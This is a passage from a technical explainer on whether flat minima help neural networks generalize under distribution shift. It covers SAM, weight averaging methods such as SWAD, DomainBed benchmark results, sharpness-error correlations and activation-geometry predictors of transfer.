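In the earlier two-weight model, with loss (ab − 1)², the highest loss within a distance ρ = 0.05 of the minimum is about 0.005 for a = b = 1 and about 0.25 for a = 10, b = 0.1. SAM therefore favours a = b = 1. A variant called adaptive SAM makes the uphill step larger for larger weights, so it favours neither minimum.

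Entropy-SGD averages over a neighbourhood, whereas SAM uses only the worst point in it. SAM therefore depends mainly on the steepest direction, as the stability condition does, and doesn't directly search for the dense regions of perceptron theory. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that SAM can converge to a sharp minimum even on a convex loss that also has a flat one. In deep networks, *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) found that SAM reached better regions but could stop near a steep side.

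### Averaging the weights of several networks

Weight averaging uses the mean of the weights from several trained versions of a network. In the perceptron, the mean of many solutions predicts better than a typical solution. In a deep network, the mean can be useless because the loss may be high between two solutions. Weight averaging therefore depends on the solutions surrounding a region of low loss, a condition SAM does not need because it considers only a small neighbourhood.

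Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, averaged the weights from every step of a single training run between the point where the loss on held-out images stopped falling and the point where it had clearly risen again. They found that ordinary training ended near the edge of a flat region, while the average lay near its centre. Zambon and colleagues found a similar geometry in their two-layer networks, where gradient descent ended on spikes around a compact centre.

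Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, instead averaged networks from separate runs that differed in learning rate, weight decay and data augmentation. All runs started from the same pretrained weights, which usually keeps the loss low on the straight lines between the trained networks. When the training settings were too extreme, or the last layers started from different weights, the averaged network could do worse than the individual networks. A shared start isn't always enough, since the BERT copies described earlier had one and still fell into two clusters.

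If the networks are close together in weight space, averaging their weights is almost the same as averaging their predictions. Suppose a network with weights a and b outputs abx for input x, and two trained versions have weights (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2). Both output 0.96x, while a network with the averaged weights (1, 1) outputs x, a difference of 0.04x. With weights (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), the difference is 0.01x. Halving the distance between the networks divides the difference by four, because the first-order effects of their deviations from the mean cancel and leave only second-order terms.

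### Why flatness might help

A change in the inputs changes the loss landscape. If the new landscape is roughly the old one moved sideways, a network in the middle of a flat region still has a low loss, while one in a narrow valley may not. Cha and colleagues turned this intuition into a bound, for a loss between 0 and 1 and a labelling rule that stays the same:

loss on new inputs < highest training loss within distance γ + half the divergence between old and new inputs + a term that depends on sample size and γ.

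The divergence is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs, so it lies between 0 and 2. When the inputs don't overlap, as with photographs and pencil sketches, half the divergence is 1 and the bound allows any loss. Ramé and colleagues add that flatness and divergence are separate terms in the sum, so a flatter solution lowers the bound by the same amount whether or not the inputs have changed. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect flatness to help more under distribution shift than without it.

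### Results on DomainBed

DomainBed is a benchmark of five image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a network on all but one of a collection's domains and test it on the one left out, repeating this for each domain. They choose the training settings using only held-out images from the training domains. The table shows percentage accuracy on the unseen domains for ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet.

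| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original result | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SWAD with SAM | 87.1 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 65.5 |
| Ordinary training, last layer trained first | 85.9 | 78.1 | 69.4 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 65.6 |
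| Diverse averaging of 60 runs, last layer trained first | 89.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 68.0 |

The original baseline makes the gains look larger than they are. When Cha and colleagues repeated ordinary training, with three times as many steps on DomainNet, its average rose to 64.2%. This reduces SWAD's gain over ordinary training from 3.6 points to 2.7, and SAM's from 1.2 to 0.3. Diverse averaging gains 2.4 points over ordinary training from the same starting point.

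In a separate comparison on PACS, SAM raised test accuracy on the training domains from 96.6% to 97.4%, but its gain on the unseen domain, from 85.3% to 85.5%, was not statistically significant. SWAD reached 97.7% on the training domains and 87.1% on the unseen one. CutMix, a data augmentation method that pastes pieces of images into one another, did almost as well as SWAD on the training domains but lowered accuracy on the unseen one to 83.8%. Better test accuracy on the training domains is therefore not enough to explain SWAD's gain on the unseen domain.

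SWAD also helped outside DomainBed. It raised accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76.5% to 77.0%, and on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, from 36.7% to 38.8%. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) uses ImageNet-R to test newer variants of SAM.

### Later tests of SAM

Schapiro and Zhao compared the Adam optimiser with SAM and seven of its variants on four small tasks. The table gives percentage accuracies on the shifted data.

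| Change in the inputs | Adam | SAM | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits rotated by 60 degrees | 25.3 | 26.1 | 27.2 |
| Digits with 1 added to every pixel | 85.0 | 93.9 | 96.5 |
| Forest plots at a different distance from water | 69.8 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| School portraits from later years | 86.4 | 87.8 | 90.8 |

They report that SAM outperformed Adam by 4.76% on average, a relative improvement that amounts to 3.4 percentage points. About two-thirds of that gain comes from the brightened digits. SAM's learning rate was also ten times Adam's. A higher learning rate can itself lead to flatter solutions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of SAM's uphill step from that of the learning rate.

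*Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (2025) combined SAM with a curriculum that orders the training examples by difficulty. Among four DomainBed collections, it reported the most notable improvement on TerraIncognita, where plain SAM had done worse than ordinary training. The curriculum may therefore matter more there than the search for flatness.

### Comparing sharpness across many networks

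If flatness itself makes networks robust, then among networks trained on the same data, the flatter ones should do better on shifted inputs. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested this on several large collections of networks. To avoid the rescaling objection, they used adaptive sharpness, the largest rise in training loss when each weight may change by at most a small fraction of its own size, typically 0.2%. They then computed the rank correlation between sharpness and error, which is 1 if the sharper network in every pair has the higher error and −1 if it always has the lower error.

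| Networks | Shifted inputs | Relation between sharpness and error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Artistic renditions, sketches and unusually hard photographs | Close to zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, all but one fine-tuned on ImageNet | The same | Consistently negative, so flatter networks did worse |
| 50 of the BERT copies of McCoy and colleagues | Sentence pairs that share their words but not their meaning | At most 0.04 |
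| 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | Corrupted images | No clear trend |

The BERT copies are a particularly good test because they differ only in their random seeds. Their error on one kind of sentence pair ranged from 45% to 95%, and sharpness barely predicted which copies would do well.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Andriushchenko and colleagues kept only networks with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter ones had lower error on ordinary test images. This relation disappeared when they compared ResNets trained with different augmentation. Earlier studies that found a strong relation may therefore have compared networks that were too similar.

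The learning rate explains part of the reversal. A higher rate tends to give flatter networks and can help when training starts from random weights. But when training starts from CLIP, large steps damage features that CLIP learned from a much larger data set. The flattest fine-tuned networks therefore tended to keep the least of CLIP's robustness.

The best measure of sharpness also depends on the task. In the earlier model with a pair of weights for each input, average sharpness depends on the sum of the absolute products, but a suitably scaled worst-case sharpness equals the largest product. Suppose one solution has products (2, 0, 0, 0) and another has (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6). The sums are 2 and 2.4, so the solution that uses a single input has lower average sharpness. The largest products are 2 and 0.6, so the solution that uses all four inputs has lower worst-case sharpness. Which solution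 predicts better depends on how many inputs matter for the task.

Later work has not restored a general link between flatness and performance on shifted data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) calls the relation "not totally clear yet". *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, which could coincide with better robustness. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) still cites the 2023 result that the correlation is high only for particular combinations of architecture and data set.

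### Flatness, variance or features

Weight averaging could improve accuracy on shifted data because the averaged weights lie in a flatter region, because averaging cancels random differences between networks, or because the training procedure leads to different features. Several experiments help distinguish these explanations.

Adding SAM to weight averaging tests whether flatter solutions do better under distribution shift. Ramé and colleagues trained networks on three domains of OfficeHome and tested them on the fourth, which contains artworks. Accuracy was 62.9% with ordinary training, 63.5% with SAM and 65.0% with a moving average of the weights in a single run. The moving average did better than SAM even though their solutions were about equally flat. Combining the two gave even flatter solutions but no further gain in accuracy. When they averaged the weights of 20 separate runs, accuracy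 was 67.3% with ordinary training and 66.7% with SAM. Adding SAM to SWAD also lowered its average accuracy on DomainBed.

However, *Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Few-Shot Domain Adaptation* (Xu, 2023) reports that combining SAM with weight averaging helped, in experiments that included adapting networks with a few labelled examples from the new domain. Flatness could also still explain why SWAD did better than SAM on PACS, where Cha and colleagues found that SWAD's solutions were flatter. The OfficeHome result is hard to explain this way, because making the averaged solutions flatter brought no gain there.

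Ramé and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to reduced variance. If M networks come from similar training runs and their weights are close enough to average, the expected squared error is approximately

bias² + v/M + (1 − 1/M)c,

where v is the variance of one network's prediction between runs and c is the covariance between two networks' predictions. Suppose v = 1. Averaging 20 networks lowers the variance part of the error to 0.525 if c = 0.5, but only to 0.905 if c = 0.9. Networks that make different mistakes therefore benefit more from averaging. This fits the experiments, in which averages over separate runs outperformed averages over a single run. It may also explain why SAM doesn't combine well with averaging, since the networks along a SAM run made more similar mistakes.

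The clearest evidence for the variance explanation comes from averaging predictions instead of weights. In one set of experiments, ordinary training reached 64.6% accuracy on DomainBed. Averaging the weights of 20 networks raised this to 66.8%, and averaging the predictions of the same 20 networks raised it to 67.1%. Averaging predictions doesn't produce a single point in weight space, so the flatness of an averaged solution can't explain the gain from averaging predictions.

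The formula also predicts that averaging won't reduce bias, which is the error that all the networks have in common. Ramé and colleagues tested this with coloured digits whose colour indicates one label during training and the opposite label at test time. Weight averaging did not solve the problem, because all the networks had learned to rely on colour and so the averaged network did too. Their theory links variance to new kinds of input and bias to changes in how inputs relate to labels, though the part about variance assumes very wide networks.

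Pretrained features also matter. Ordinary training, without any averaging, improved from 64.6% to 65.6% when Ramé and colleagues first trained the last layer on its own, which is meant to protect those features. The fine-tuned CLIP networks provide stronger evidence. Small learning rates preserved more of CLIP's features but led to sharper solutions, so these networks should do better on shifted images if features matter more, and worse if flatness does. They did better.

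### Predicting transfer from activations

Researchers can also study a network's features directly, through its activations. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, ICLR 2026) uses the layer just before the output. Each image gives one point in that layer's activation space, and the images of one class form a cloud of points. The geometry of these clouds is in activation space, not weight space.

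Their theory builds on Gardner's work on perceptron capacity. It asks how many dimensions a linear classifier needs to separate the clouds after a random projection. For P classes, the answer is

P × D / [Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)],

where D is the effective dimension of the clouds, R is their effective radius relative to their centres, and Ψ, the utility, is a number between 0 and 1 that is low if the network has compressed the clouds without making them much easier to separate.

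Chou and colleagues trained networks of five architectures on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, weight decay, optimiser and random seed. All the networks had more than 99% training accuracy and 88% to 95% test accuracy. They then froze each network's features and trained a new linear classifier on them to recognise 100 other classes. Networks with a higher effective dimension and utility on the original images did better on the new classes. Chou and colleagues report that effective dimension had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.95 with accuracy on the new classes, depending on the architecture, and 0.12 to 0.76 with accuracy on the original classes.

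A low dimension makes the original classes easier to separate, but it may also mean that the network has discarded features that other tasks need. The relation holds only among networks that have learned the original task about equally well, because untrained networks also have a very high dimension and predict poorly.

The researchers also compared two published sets of weights for each of 20 ImageNet architectures on nine other image collections. Where dimension and utility favoured the same set, that set did better in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the set with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time, although that figure seems to cover all 20 architectures, not just those where dimension and utility agreed. Choosing by dimension and utility was right in only 5 of 18 comparisons on the two largest vision transformers.

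These results concern new classes, for which the network gets a new final layer. On corrupted images with the original classes, the link with dimension disappeared, and ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor, though not always reliable. Chou and colleagues compared their measures with accuracy, confidence and other statistics of the activations, but not with flatness in weight space. It is therefore still unknown whether flat solutions tend to have activations that transfer well.
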